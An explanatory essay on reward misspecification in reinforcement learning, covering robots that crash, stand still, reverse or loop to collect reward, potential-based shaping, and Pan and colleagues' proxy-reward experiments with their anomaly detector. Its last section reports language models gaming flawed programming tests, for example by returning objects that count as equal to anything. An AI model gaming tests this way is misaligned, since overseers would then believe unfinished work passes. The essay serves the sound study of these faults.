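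Robots may also stand still when people reuse a published reward function. In *Legged robots stand still*, a post on a software forum, RainJCloude reports training the four-legged Solo12 with rewards written for another robot, ANYmal. After several falls, the Solo12 stood still, even though it was rewarded for following speed commands. The post doesn't establish the cause, but it may be that penalties suited to one robot are too large for another.

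### Robots that crash to stop the losses

When Sun and colleagues made the collision penalty too small, their robot learned to crash, which they explain as a way to end the episode and avoid further negative rewards.

Giving way made the problem worse. To let another agent out of the hallway, the robot has to back away from its goal, which loses progress and uses energy. Backing up from 5 metres to 6 metres away loses 11 points (36 − 25) before any energy penalty, so a crash, which loses 10, looks like the better option. The robot could regain the 11 points by returning to where it was. But Sun and colleagues also found that robots that had learned to yield took a long time to learn to reach the goal, and until then they would lose the points without regaining them.

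*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) describes a less certain case. A simulated arm must reach a goal past two pillars it can't see, learning where they are from the reward. Hao compared a reward that penalises closeness to the pillars with one that penalises only contact. In preliminary runs, where a collision ended the episode, the arm trained without the closeness penalty eventually collided in 100 per cent of episodes. Hao calls this "a failure to learn" and doesn't explain what caused it.

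Crashing to end the episode early would fit the reward weights in the final design, if the preliminary runs used the same ones. At each step the arm loses 0.05 points plus its distance from the goal in metres. It loses another 0.2 points for a collision and gains 5 for reaching the goal. If the goal is 0.4 metres away, an arm that hovers at its starting point for all 100 steps loses 45 points, while one that ends the episode by hitting a pillar on the fifth step loses about 2.5. Reaching the goal in 12 steps gains about 2.4 points, so a skilled arm should do that, but an arm that can't reach the goal scores better by hitting a pillar than by hovering.

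A simpler explanation is that the arm heads directly for the goal. Hao placed the pillars so that the straight line from the start to any goal passes through at least one of them. An arm that takes this line hits a pillar every time, and if the collision ends the episode, it never discovers the 5 points beyond. Removing the pillars after training could distinguish the two explanations. The arm can't see them, so it would move as before. It would now reach the goal if it had learned to head there, but would go to where a pillar used to be if it had learned to end the episode.

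### Rewards for surviving

Sun and colleagues fixed this with a survival reward, which gives the robot at least 0.01 points for each step that it stays in the episode without crashing. (Their printed formula takes the smaller of two values where it evidently should take the larger.) Since the robot no longer loses points on any step before a crash, it can't avoid losses by crashing.

However, a robot also earns a survival reward by standing still. Suppose the robot in the first example gets 2 points per step for surviving, minus its step penalty of 1. It gains 100 points if it does nothing for 100 steps, but only 40 if it finishes in 40 steps. The designer wants it to finish, so the bonus for finishing has to exceed the 60 points the robot loses by ending the episode early. Sun and colleagues' floor gives just 1 point per 100 steps, so a large arrival reward easily outweighs it.

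The floor also removes the difference in reward between a robot that backs away to yield and one that wanders off, since both get 0.01 points. Because advances still earn their full reward and retreats lose no points, a robot could also gain by moving back and forth. Sun and colleagues don't describe that behaviour, but they found that their robot became more aggressive as training went on, relying on the others to give way.

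Survival rewards suit walking better than tasks with a finish, because a walking robot that stays upright longer isn't delaying the end of its task. *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2025) gives a survival reward for as long as the episode continues, alongside rewards for following the commanded velocity. The velocity rewards have to be large enough to make walking worth the risk of a fall. *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (2026) rewards standing still only when the commanded forward speed is close to zero.

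Designers can also penalize the robot for ending the episode. *Whleaper* (2025), a paper on a two-legged robot with wheels, sets a large penalty for termination so that the robot quickly learns to balance. In the first example, any crash penalty above 99 points would make an immediate crash worse than waiting out the episode. But a heavier penalty for falling also gives a robot more reason to halt in front of the stepping stones, unless the penalty grows only as the robot improves.

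### Rewards for moving and penalties for lingering

Designers can directly discourage standing still by rewarding speed. Sun and colleagues tried setting a desired speed, which got the robot moving. But a robot should stand still while letting someone through a narrow hallway, and the speed reward made it behave abnormally in that situation.

A movement bonus can also reward movement that leads nowhere. In *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a small car-like robot to escape dead ends. The robot earns 500 points for reaching the goal and loses 100 for a collision or 500 for a more serious crash. To discourage freezing, they add its speed and turning rate to the reward at every step, and forward and backward motion count equally. They also reward speed in the direction of the exit.

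Under Xiong and colleagues' formulas, a robot at full speed and full steering lock earns up to 4.6 points per step for movement alone. If it could keep this up for a full 500-step episode, it would collect about 2,300 points, far more than the reward for reaching the goal. Discounting removes most of this incentive. With their discount factor of 0.99, this movement is worth about 455 points at the start of the episode, slightly less than reaching the goal immediately. In practice, the robot learned to escape and outperformed the conventional planners they tested.

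Designers can also penalize a robot for staying in one place. In *Sight Over Site*, Kuhlmann, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to move until a target came into view. The robot earned up to 0.2 points per step for facing the target, even with a wall in between, and learned to rotate in place until time ran out. *Sight Over Site* explains that the robot was collecting the reward for facing the target.

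Under the published weights, a robot gains 10 points for success and loses 10 for a collision or a timeout. A robot that keeps facing the target also gains up to 0.15 points per step after a general step penalty of 0.05, or about 15 points over an episode. It finishes with about 5 points after the timeout penalty, while a robot that collides at the start finishes with about −10. A successful trip earns roughly 15 points or more, but only if the robot can complete it.

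Kuhlmann and colleagues added a penalty of 0.5 points per step for staying within about 9 centimetres of the same spot for more than three steps. A robot that stays there for a whole episode now loses more than 40 points. This stops the rotation, but a robot that has not learned how to find the target would now score much better by hitting a wall early, which loses 10 points, than by waiting.

The finished robot seems to have learned enough to avoid that choice. In simulated tests that allowed no collisions, it brought the target into view in 81 per cent of episodes, and the same policy worked on a real four-legged robot. The reward for facing the target, which had caused the problem, remained. Walking in small circles to avoid the new penalty wouldn't help, because the robot can lose up to 1 point per step for facing away from the target, five times the most it can gain by facing towards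 it.

### Collisions that do not end the episode

Hao fixed this by letting the arm pass through the pillars. The arm loses 0.2 points for each step it spends inside one, but the episode continues. The arm can no longer crash to stop losing points, and if it hits a pillar, it can still reach the goal and learn from the reward there.

The arm therefore receives only a small penalty for a collision. A pillar is 6 centimetres wide and the arm can move 5 centimetres per step, so it can pass through in one or two steps and lose 0.2 to 0.4 points. A detour that adds one step loses about 0.25 points when the goal is 20 centimetres away. The arm trained without the closeness penalty learned to avoid most collisions, but it passed within about 1 centimetre of the pillars. When Hao enlarged the pillars from 3 to 5.5 centimetres in radius without retraining the arm, it collided in 90 per cent of episodes.

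A heavier collision penalty didn't reliably help. Hao raised it to 25 and then 50 times its original value and trained ten runs at each level. With the largest pillars, only one run at 25 times and two at 50 times still reached the goal safely at least half the time. Hao attributes this to the contact penalty being the same at every distance outside the pillar, so the shortest safe path runs right along its surface however heavy the penalty is.

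The penalty for closeness, which applies within 8 centimetres of a pillar, did far better. All 30 runs passed the same test, and the arm kept about 5 centimetres clear. Its path was 19 per cent longer, and by the end of training it reached 93.5 per cent of goals, against 99 per cent for the arm without the penalty. When Hao doubled the weight on closeness, three of ten runs never learned to reach the goal, so this penalty can also keep the robot from its task if it is too large.

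### Clipping the reward at zero

Code for training legged robots often prevents negative total rewards. LeggedGym-Ex, a training framework built on legged_gym, has a setting named "only_positive_rewards", which is on by default according to the framework's documentation, *legged robot config*. With this kind of clipping, the program adds up the rewards and penalties for a step and replaces a negative total with zero. A robot that earns 1 point for following its command and incurs 0.4 points in penalties gets 0.6. If the penalties come to 3 points, it gets 0 instead of −2.

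Clipping the reward at zero removes the incentive to end an episode early, because continuing can no longer add negative reward. Unlike a survival reward, it doesn't reward the robot for standing still. But it can also leave falling unpenalized. *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes a simulated four-legged Go1 robot whose reward has a floor of zero. The step on which it falls earns exactly 0, and the main experiments didn't use the optional penalty for falling. The Go1 therefore loses only the reward it would have earned afterwards, which strongly deters falling once it walks well but has no effect early in training if it is earning zero at every step anyway.

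If each step's total reward can't fall below zero, a robot early in training may earn zero whatever it does, because its penalties exceed its rewards. Training then can't distinguish slightly better actions from much worse ones. A skilled robot can also exploit this floor, since once a step's total has reached zero, using more force or effort on that step doesn't lower the reward.

A designer can avoid some of this by clipping the reward at different limits. *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* limits the robot's reward to between −50 and 50 points per step and deducts 4 points for a fall. Limits this wide leave ordinary penalties at full strength, so the designer still has to make sure that the robot can't expect to lose more than 4 points by staying upright.

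Limiting extreme penalties can also help by making the return easier to estimate. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) compares rewards for holding a machine steady at a target. Under one reward with very large penalties, the trained controller held a two-link pendulum in place for 0.018 seconds. Capping the penalties raised this to 5.72 seconds, and raised the time for a robot arm from 0.008 to 9.46 seconds. On the pendulum, the squared error in the network's estimates of return fell from about 26 million to about 1,000. A gentler reward that needed no cap did better still, with the pendulum held for 6.87 seconds and the arm for 14.58.

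*CaT* (2024) replaces the penalty with a cut in future reward. When a legged robot breaks a rule during training, the method scales down all its later rewards, with bigger cuts for worse violations. If the robot's expected future reward is 80 points, a cut of a quarter removes 20 of them. But if it is -80 points, the same cut raises it to -60, which rewards the robot for breaking the rule. The method therefore depends on future rewards being positive. Clipping rewards at zero would keep them from being negative, but an untrained robot with an expected future reward of zero would still lose nothing by breaking a rule.

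## Agents that reverse or go round in circles

In November 2018, a hobbyist who posts on Twitter as Custard Smingleigh described connecting a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to teach it to move around without bumping into things. It earned reward for speed and lost reward whenever its bumper sensors registered a hit. According to the hobbyist, the Roomba learned to drive backwards because it has no bumpers on the back.

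The story is an anecdote, and the post doesn't give the size of the reward or the penalty, or explain how the training worked. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of a list that Krakovna compiled, quotes the post and credits a Tumblr blog for passing it on, but links to no video or paper. Krakovna drew the list from earlier collections and, in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, invited readers to submit more examples through a form. A behaviour can be on the list because somebody reported it, even if nobody has reproduced it.

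Simple arithmetic makes the story believable, though. Suppose the vacuum earns 1 point per metre and loses 5 for each registered bump, and an untrained vacuum hits something every 3 metres. Driving forwards loses it 2 points per 3 metres, while reversing earns it 3, because the sensors miss the collisions. Driving forwards would also earn 3 points if the vacuum learned to steer round every obstacle, but reversing earns them without that skill. A heavier penalty doesn't help, since it lowers the return from driving forwards but not from reversing.

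The designer wanted to penalise the vacuum's collisions but penalised only presses on its front bumper. A rear bumper would detect collisions when the vacuum reverses. A penalty for reversing might also work, but it would discourage the vacuum from backing out of a corner.

A published experiment with a Lego robot had a similar result. Vamplew (2004), in *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, ran a learning algorithm on board the robot to see how well the kits suited teaching. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the robot earned reward for staying on a track and could turn left, turn right or move forward. It had no reverse action, but it learned to creep backwards by alternating left and right turns. It reversed along a straight section instead of following the track round a curve. If the reward was the same everywhere on the track, the robot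 could not earn more by attempting the curve.

Reversing can also come from a mistake in the reward formula. The reward in NVIDIA's *Exploring the RL problem*, a tutorial on training simulated wheeled robots called Jetbots, is a robot's forward speed multiplied by a measure of how well its heading matches a commanded direction. A robot that faces the right way and drives forwards at speed 2 earns 2 × 1 = 2. If it faces the opposite way and reverses at the same speed, both numbers are negative, and it earns (−2) × (−1) = 2. The Jetbots learned to reverse whenever the command pointed behind them. NVIDIA says this may be desirable, and the robots did travel in the commanded direction, but it would be a poor result for a robot whose only bumper or camera was at the front.

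### Net-positive loops

Suppose a robot moves one metre per step and its goal is ten metres away. It earns 1 point for each metre forward, loses 0.5 for each metre back, and earns 10 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. Otherwise the episode ends after 100 steps. Driving straight to the goal earns 10 + 10 = 20 points, but rocking back and forth for all 100 steps earns 50 − 25 = 25.

If the robot moves a metre forward and then a metre back, it ends up where it started with half a point more. This is a net-positive loop, a sequence of actions that returns the agent to its starting state with a gain in reward, so repeating it adds more reward each time. The robot in the previous section that turned on the spot to keep facing its target was collecting reward through such a loop.

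A shorter time limit doesn't remove the loop if the robot still has steps to spare. Rocking earns a quarter of a point per step, so with fewer than 80 steps it earns less than the 20 points for driving to the goal, but the robot can do both. With 100 steps, it can rock for 90 and then drive to the goal, which earns 22.5 + 20 = 42.5 points. Even two spare steps make one loop worthwhile. A bigger bonus for reaching the goal doesn't remove the loop either. It only strengthens the incentive to arrive before time runs out, and a designer who checked only whether the robot arrived would count the result as a success.

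Discounting can stop the agent from looping, because rocking back and forth delays the points for the trip. With a discount factor of 0.95, going straight to the goal is worth 14.3 points, and looping once first lowers this to 13.5. With a factor of 0.99, going straight there is worth 18.70 points, and looping once first raises this to 18.83.

A penalty on every step can also remove the loop if it is large enough, in this case more than 0.25 points. The penalty is too small in an example from Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). The agent loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at the goal, and the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. The agent now gains 1 point overall by stepping forward and then back, so going round in circles becomes better than finishing. A larger step penalty would stop this, but it could also encourage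 the agent to end the episode early.

### The bicycle and the boat

The best-known early case is a simulated bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to learn to balance and then to ride to a goal, which was 1,000 metres away. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they explain that their first reward function gave the agent points for heading towards the goal but deducted none for heading away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. (*Specification Gaming Examples* has it circling the goal, which would have meant that it at least got there.)

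If the reward was proportional to the distance gained, each lap of a circle with a radius of 35 metres earned the bicycle reward for getting 70 metres closer to the goal. It lost nothing for then moving 70 metres further away. A lap is about 220 metres long, so after a little over 14 laps, or 3.1 kilometres, the bicycle would have earned as much for progress as it would by riding straight to the goal, and it could keep going. *Specification Gaming Examples* adds that the loop was physically stable, which probably made it easy to find for an agent that had only just learned to balance.

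OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat that went in circles for a different reason. The racing game CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets along the course but doesn't directly reward progress round it. OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark for learning algorithms, assuming that a player's score would reflect how well it raced.

The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it turned in a large circle, knocking over three targets and timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way. Most people who play a racing game are trying to finish the race, so the higher score doesn't show that the agent was the better racer.

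Randløv and Alstrøm wrote the reward that sent the bicycle in circles, whereas the boat's reward came with the game. Krakovna and colleagues nevertheless treat the points for targets as a shaping reward, which is fair if the objective is to finish the race. The boat's behavior was not a failure if the objective is to score as many points as possible.

### Potential-based shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a general repair for such loops in 1999. The designer gives every state s a number, Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives a shaping reward on top of the true reward:

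F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the shaping reward is simply the change in potential. Suppose the agent goes from state A to B, then to C, and back to A. Its shaping rewards add up to:

(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) + (Φ(C) − Φ(B)) + (Φ(A) − Φ(C)) = 0

Each potential is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. The same happens in a loop of any length, whatever potentials the designer chose, so the agent can't gain shaping reward by going round in circles.

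In the ten-metre example, let the true reward be the 10 points for reaching the goal and the potential be the number of metres the robot has advanced from the start. The robot still earns 1 point for a metre forward but now loses 1 point for a metre back, instead of 0.5.

| Behaviour | Return with −0.5 per metre back | Return with potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight to the goal | 20 | 20 |
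| Rock for 100 steps | 25 | 0 |
| Rock for 90 steps, then drive to the goal | 42.5 | 20 |

Rocking first no longer increases the robot's total reward, but it doesn't reduce it either. With a discount factor below 1 or a small penalty for each step, the robot would earn more by finishing sooner.

Some standard training environments already reward progress in this way. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* tasks, a robot earns reward in proportion to how much closer it got to the goal during the last step, and loses reward in the same proportion for getting further away. The formula omits the discount factor γ, which matters slightly if the training algorithm discounts. With γ = 0.99, a robot that earns 1 point for a step forward and then loses 1 for a step back is left with 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 points. Under Ng, Harada and Russell's formula, the step forward from the start earns 0.99 and the two steps cancel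 exactly.

Software for legged robots often clips each step's reward at zero. This can undo the repair, because the robot no longer loses points for moving back a metre. Rocking back and forth for 100 steps then earns 50 points, twice as much as under the original faulty reward.

### Why the best policy stays the same

The cancellation works for whole episodes as well as for loops. In an episode of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to:

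γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start)

All the potentials in between cancel. If the potential at the end is always zero, every policy's return changes by the same amount, −Φ(start). Klassen writes this for the expected return V from a state s:

V(with shaping) = V(without shaping) − Φ(s)

A change that is equal for all policies can't alter their ranking. The same policies are therefore best with and without the shaping, as Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem states. Nearly best policies also stay nearly best.

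Designers can easily overlook the condition about the end of the episode. In the ten-metre example, a robot that stops one metre short and waits for the time limit keeps 9 points of shaping reward, even though its true return is zero. This does no harm here, because reaching the goal earns 20. In a task with several possible destinations, however, the leftover points could give the wrong one the highest return. The designer can prevent this by setting the potential to zero when the episode ends, wherever the robot is. The last step then takes back the 9 points. The full returns are 10 for reaching the goal and 0 for anything else, so shaping affects only the timing of the rewards.

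Receiving rewards earlier still helps, because a robot that receives no reward until it reaches the goal has little to learn from. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several learning algorithms, an agent with potential-based shaping makes exactly the same updates throughout learning as an agent without shaping whose initial estimates of future return come from the potentials. The potential therefore works like an initial guess about which states are good, and experience can later correct that guess.

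The ideal potential for each state would be the return that the best policy would earn from it. A designer who knew those returns would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is an estimate. Klassen describes how Ng, Harada and Russell estimated it for a grid in which the agent loses 1 point per step and each attempted move succeeds 80 per cent of the time. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 and made the result negative. On a ten-by-ten grid, the corner opposite the goal is 18 squares away, so its potential would be −22.5.

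A second grid suggests how to repair the boat race. The agent had to collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the state included a record of the flags it had already collected. The potential depended on n, the number of subgoals completed, and on t, the estimated number of steps needed to reach the goal directly:

Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

If t is 40, each new flag raises the potential by 8. Returning to an old flag doesn't change n, so it earns nothing. A designer could treat the targets in CoastRunners the same way, counting each one only the first time the boat hits it, and add a separate true reward for finishing the race.

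### A wrong true reward stays wrong

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the true reward, even when that reward is badly set. If a car loses 100 points for crashing and gains nothing for arriving, a designer might add a potential equal to the distance driven, hoping to get it to move. A car that drives 500 metres and stops safely gains 500 points along the way but loses them when the episode ends. Its return is 0, the same as a parked car's, and any risk of a crash makes driving worse than staying parked.

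If the designer leaves out the deduction at the end, the car does have an incentive to drive. But the points for distance then become part of the car's objective and are no longer shaping in Ng, Harada and Russell's sense, so the designer should decide whether distance is worth rewarding for its own sake.

The reversing vacuum has the same problem. A potential that rises as the vacuum covers more of the floor might help it learn to explore, but the bumper penalty would still not apply to collisions behind it. In the boat race, adding potential-based shaping to the game's score would leave circling in the lagoon as the better policy, because the score itself rewards circling.

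The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy. Suppose the potential is based on straight-line distance and a dead end points towards the goal. The robot earns points for driving in and loses them for backing out. These gains and losses balance over a complete trip, but a robot that has never completed one may learn to stay at the closed end. The hallway robot in the previous section had a progress reward that also cancelled over any loop, but it still stalled because the energy penalty at each step could exceed the reward for moving closer.

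Other kinds of shaping can be harmless in a particular task. In the ten-metre example, a penalty of 2 points for each metre back would make every loop lose points, and driving straight to the goal would still be best. But the designer loses the general guarantee, and so has to know enough about the task to rule out bad cases. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a generalised form of the zero-sum condition for loops is both sufficient and necessary for preserving the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result beyond shaping and identifies all the changes to a reward function that leave the best policies unchanged.

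### Shaping in driving and robotics

Most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler shaping without the guarantee, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which tests potential-based shaping on a simulated humanoid that learns to run. Several earlier studies had found that potential-based shaping speeds up learning, but they typically used grids or other simple systems.

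Knox and colleagues also found shaping in their driving survey. They were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used it, and thought that two more arguably did. The rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, overtake other vehicles, keep their distance from traffic or steer straight. Each of these hints about how to drive can be wrong in some situation. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

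Eight of the 13 were among the papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping preserved the best policy. Only two acknowledged using shaping. One of these, on a racing game, reported that the car always tried to stay in the middle of the track, as its reward encouraged, and so didn't take the best line.

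None of this produced behaviour as obvious as a car driving in circles. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers would have noticed such behaviour during testing and changed the reward. A milder fault is harder to see, because shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach. To catch that, a designer needs to write down the true reward separately and compare two trained policies on it. Most of the eight papers compared policies by measures other than return, which makes it hard to tell whether a car that often crashed had learned badly or had learned what its reward favoured.

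## A traffic controller that stops one car to speed up the rest

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of increasing capability on nine faulty proxy rewards and scored them on a separate true reward. In several cases, the more capable agents earned more proxy reward but less true reward.

Their opening example is a simulated highway that cars join from a ramp. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which they go as fast as they can and brake when they get too close to the car ahead. The rest are self-driving, and the agent controls their acceleration. It observes only the positions and speeds of the self-driving cars and of the cars directly in front of and behind them. The true reward is higher for short commutes and gentle acceleration, but the proxy replaces commute time with the average speed of all the vehicles.

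The agent learned to merge when it had a small policy network, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, but with a larger network it stopped the self-driving car on the ramp. The highway cars greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to make room for merging cars, so the average speed rose while the passengers on the ramp stayed stuck.

Only the larger networks did this, even though stopping a car is easier than merging. Pan and colleagues define capability as the range of policies that training can effectively search, so the smaller networks may not have found this policy. If so, poor learning kept the traffic merging despite a bad reward, whereas in Jueng's grid it kept an agent from a good policy.

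### Faster traffic and longer commutes

An invented example shows how both averages can rise. Nineteen cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, and each has 2,700 metres to drive. If the ramp car stops, it is still there when the run ends after ten minutes, so its commute counts as 600 seconds.

| | Ramp car merges | Ramp car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each highway car | 27 m/s | 30 m/s |
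| Speed of the ramp car | 20 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Average speed | 26.65 m/s | 28.5 m/s |
| Commute of each highway car | 100 s | 90 s |
| Commute of the ramp car | 135 s | 600 s |
| Average commute | 101.75 s | 115.5 s |

Speed can't fall below zero, so stopping the ramp car takes only 20 metres per second off the total speed, while the highway cars add 57. But the stopped car's commute keeps getting longer, and once the car has waited more than 325 seconds, the average commute is longer than if it had merged.

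Whether stopping the ramp car scores higher than merging also depends on the amount of traffic. With six highway cars, stopping it would gain 18 metres per second and lose 20, so merging would score higher. A test in light traffic could therefore miss a fault in the reward that appears in heavy traffic.

Traffic lights can disadvantage a minority of vehicles in the same way. In *MARLens* (2024), which describes a tool for inspecting trained traffic-signal controllers, an expert noticed that one agent gave priority to the main flows and could leave other vehicles waiting unreasonably long. The expert recommended adding waiting time to the reward or limiting the length of each signal phase.

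### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan and colleagues sort faulty proxies into three kinds. One kind includes the right things but gives them the wrong weights. For example, if the true reward balances commute time against acceleration (a stand-in for carbon emissions), a proxy that underweights acceleration will lead to cars that emit too much.

Pan and colleagues use the term "ontological misspecification" for a proxy that captures the same idea with a different quantity. Congestion could reasonably be defined by long commutes or by low average speed, but the two definitions give different results when the controller stops one car.

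A proxy with the wrong scope measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time. A city that can't afford to monitor every road might measure speed only on its highways, and a controller could then push congestion onto local streets.

The earlier cases fit these categories fairly well. The town car that lost 0.00002 points for collision damage had the wrong weights, the boat race rewarded points when its designers wanted progress, and the vacuum cleaner measured collisions only at its front. The category also suggests a repair, which is to correct the weight, replace the measure, or extend the measure to cover what it leaves out.

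### Nine proxies in four simulators

Pan and colleagues used three simulators besides the traffic one. In a simulated epidemic based on data from Austin, Texas, the agent raises, lowers or keeps the level of social distancing rules. In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, it chooses an insulin dose every five minutes. In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river full of enemies. Pan and colleagues trained each agent on the proxy reward and measured it on the true reward.

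| Simulator | Kind of fault | What the proxy does | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Weights | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Weights | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Concept | Uses speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Weights | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
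| Epidemic | Concept | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Weights | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Concept | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Concept | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five the behaviour changed suddenly. Only one of the four proxies with wrong weights had this effect, compared with four of the other five. This may mean designers should worry more about what they measure than about exact weights, though nine cases are too few to establish it.

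Pan and colleagues varied capability mainly by changing the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. Larger networks don't always make better agents, so they also tried three other changes. In traffic, they varied how coarsely they rounded the agent's chosen acceleration. Finer control left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. In the epidemic, they tested more of the population, which gave the agent better information and slightly lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, they trained the agent for longer on the proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight. Both rewards rose at first, and then the true reward fell, even though larger networks had done no harm under this kind of fault.

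Not everyone would call all five cases failures. The larger epidemic policies imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They did badly only because the true reward included the political cost of restricting people before hospitals filled up. The larger diabetes policies reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the true reward was the patient's expense. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reuses these simulators but swaps the two rewards, making cost the proxy and health risk the true reward. The extra insulin would then count in the larger policies' favour.

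A bad proxy can still rise and fall with the true reward, so checking their correlation may not expose it. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs of each policy, early in training and again when the proxy reward was highest. It weakened with training but usually stayed strongly positive, even where the agent hacked the reward. Only average speed in the merge task had a negative correlation with the true reward.

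### The plane that never took off

Riverraid normally awards points for destroying enemies. For one proxy, Pan and colleagues instead rewarded the agent for surviving longer and shooting less, and kept the game's score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, so they shot less, survived longer and passed more checkpoints. Checkpoints earn points, so the true reward rose along with the proxy.

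Some of the agents, however, found a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game kept running. The plane earned more survival reward with every frame and had no need to shoot. Like the parked car, it stayed still, but the car earned nothing. A designer who looked only at survival time and shots fired might have thought these agents played very well. The table still lists the proxy as harmless because it follows the trend across network sizes, which can hide individual failures.

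### Sudden changes and how to detect them

Pan and colleagues call these sudden changes phase transitions. When the agent's neural network reaches a certain size, the proxy reward jumps, the true reward drops, and the agent's behavior changes qualitatively. A designer who tested the average-speed reward on a small network would have seen cars merging sensibly and might have approved the reward for a larger one.

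Testing several small networks and extending the trend would not have revealed the problem either. A test of a reward therefore applies only to the agent tested, and a designer who enlarges the network, trains for longer or improves the sensors needs to test again. A sudden jump in the proxy reward is a reason to check the agent's behaviour, since in this case the jump came with the drop in true reward.

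In many applications nobody can measure the true reward often enough to notice the drop. Pan and colleagues proposed a detector that doesn't need it. People first check that one policy, usually a small network, behaves acceptably, and it becomes the trusted policy. The detector runs an unknown policy and regularly compares its probabilities for each action with those the trusted policy would give in the same situation. It then combines the differences into a score by taking their average or range. A high score suggests that the unknown policy has learned something other than the intended behavior.

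They tested this on 74 policies. One of the researchers had labelled 38 of these problematic because their true reward was low. The percentages below are the chance that a detector scores a random problematic policy higher than a random acceptable one, so guessing would get 50 per cent. Both columns use the Hellinger distance to compare action probabilities.

| Task | Policies | Problematic | Average difference | Range of differences |
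|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 10 | 7 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, wrong scope | 16 | 9 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, wrong concept | 23 | 7 | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Narrowing road, wrong weights | 12 | 9 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, wrong concept | 13 | 6 | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Neither detector works on every task, and a third, which averaged a different measure of distance, scored 45.2 per cent on the epidemic, slightly worse than guessing. Bad policies were hardest to detect under the average-speed reward, which led to the stopped car. Picking the better detector for each task would require knowing beforehand which policies were bad. The samples are also small. The epidemic task has 42 pairs of a problematic and an acceptable policy, so a single pair changes the result by more than 2 percentage points. Pan and colleagues left out policies they found hard to label, which probably made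 detection easier.

More fundamentally, the method measures how much a policy differs from the trusted one, not how much harm it does, so a policy that merged far better would also look abnormal. If the detector were part of the reward, training would favour policies that evade it. Researchers still use the merge task to test training methods that account for a possibly wrong reward, as in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026).

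### Do more capable agents hack more?

Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to get worse as models grew. In recent experiments, mostly on language models, it has increased, decreased or stayed the same.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports the clearest increase in reward hacking with model size. Beigi, Jin and Huang trained models to solve programming problems and rewarded them for passing a flawed set of tests. A program could pass without solving the problem, for instance by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. By the end of training, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hacked the tests in 8 per cent of its attempts, compared with 48 per cent for a model with 7 billion parameters and 65 per cent for one with 14 billion.

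Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite. Their models answered questions about images under a reward that checked only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusing. The hacking rate fell from 42.6 per cent at 2 billion parameters to 18.3 per cent at 32 billion, but a judge model still rated 54.9 per cent of the largest model's answers worse than the ones that model gave before reinforcement learning. Under a more extreme reward, hacking fell from 67.2 to 45.5 per cent between 2 and 8 billion parameters with one training algorithm, but stayed at 67 to 68 per cent with another.

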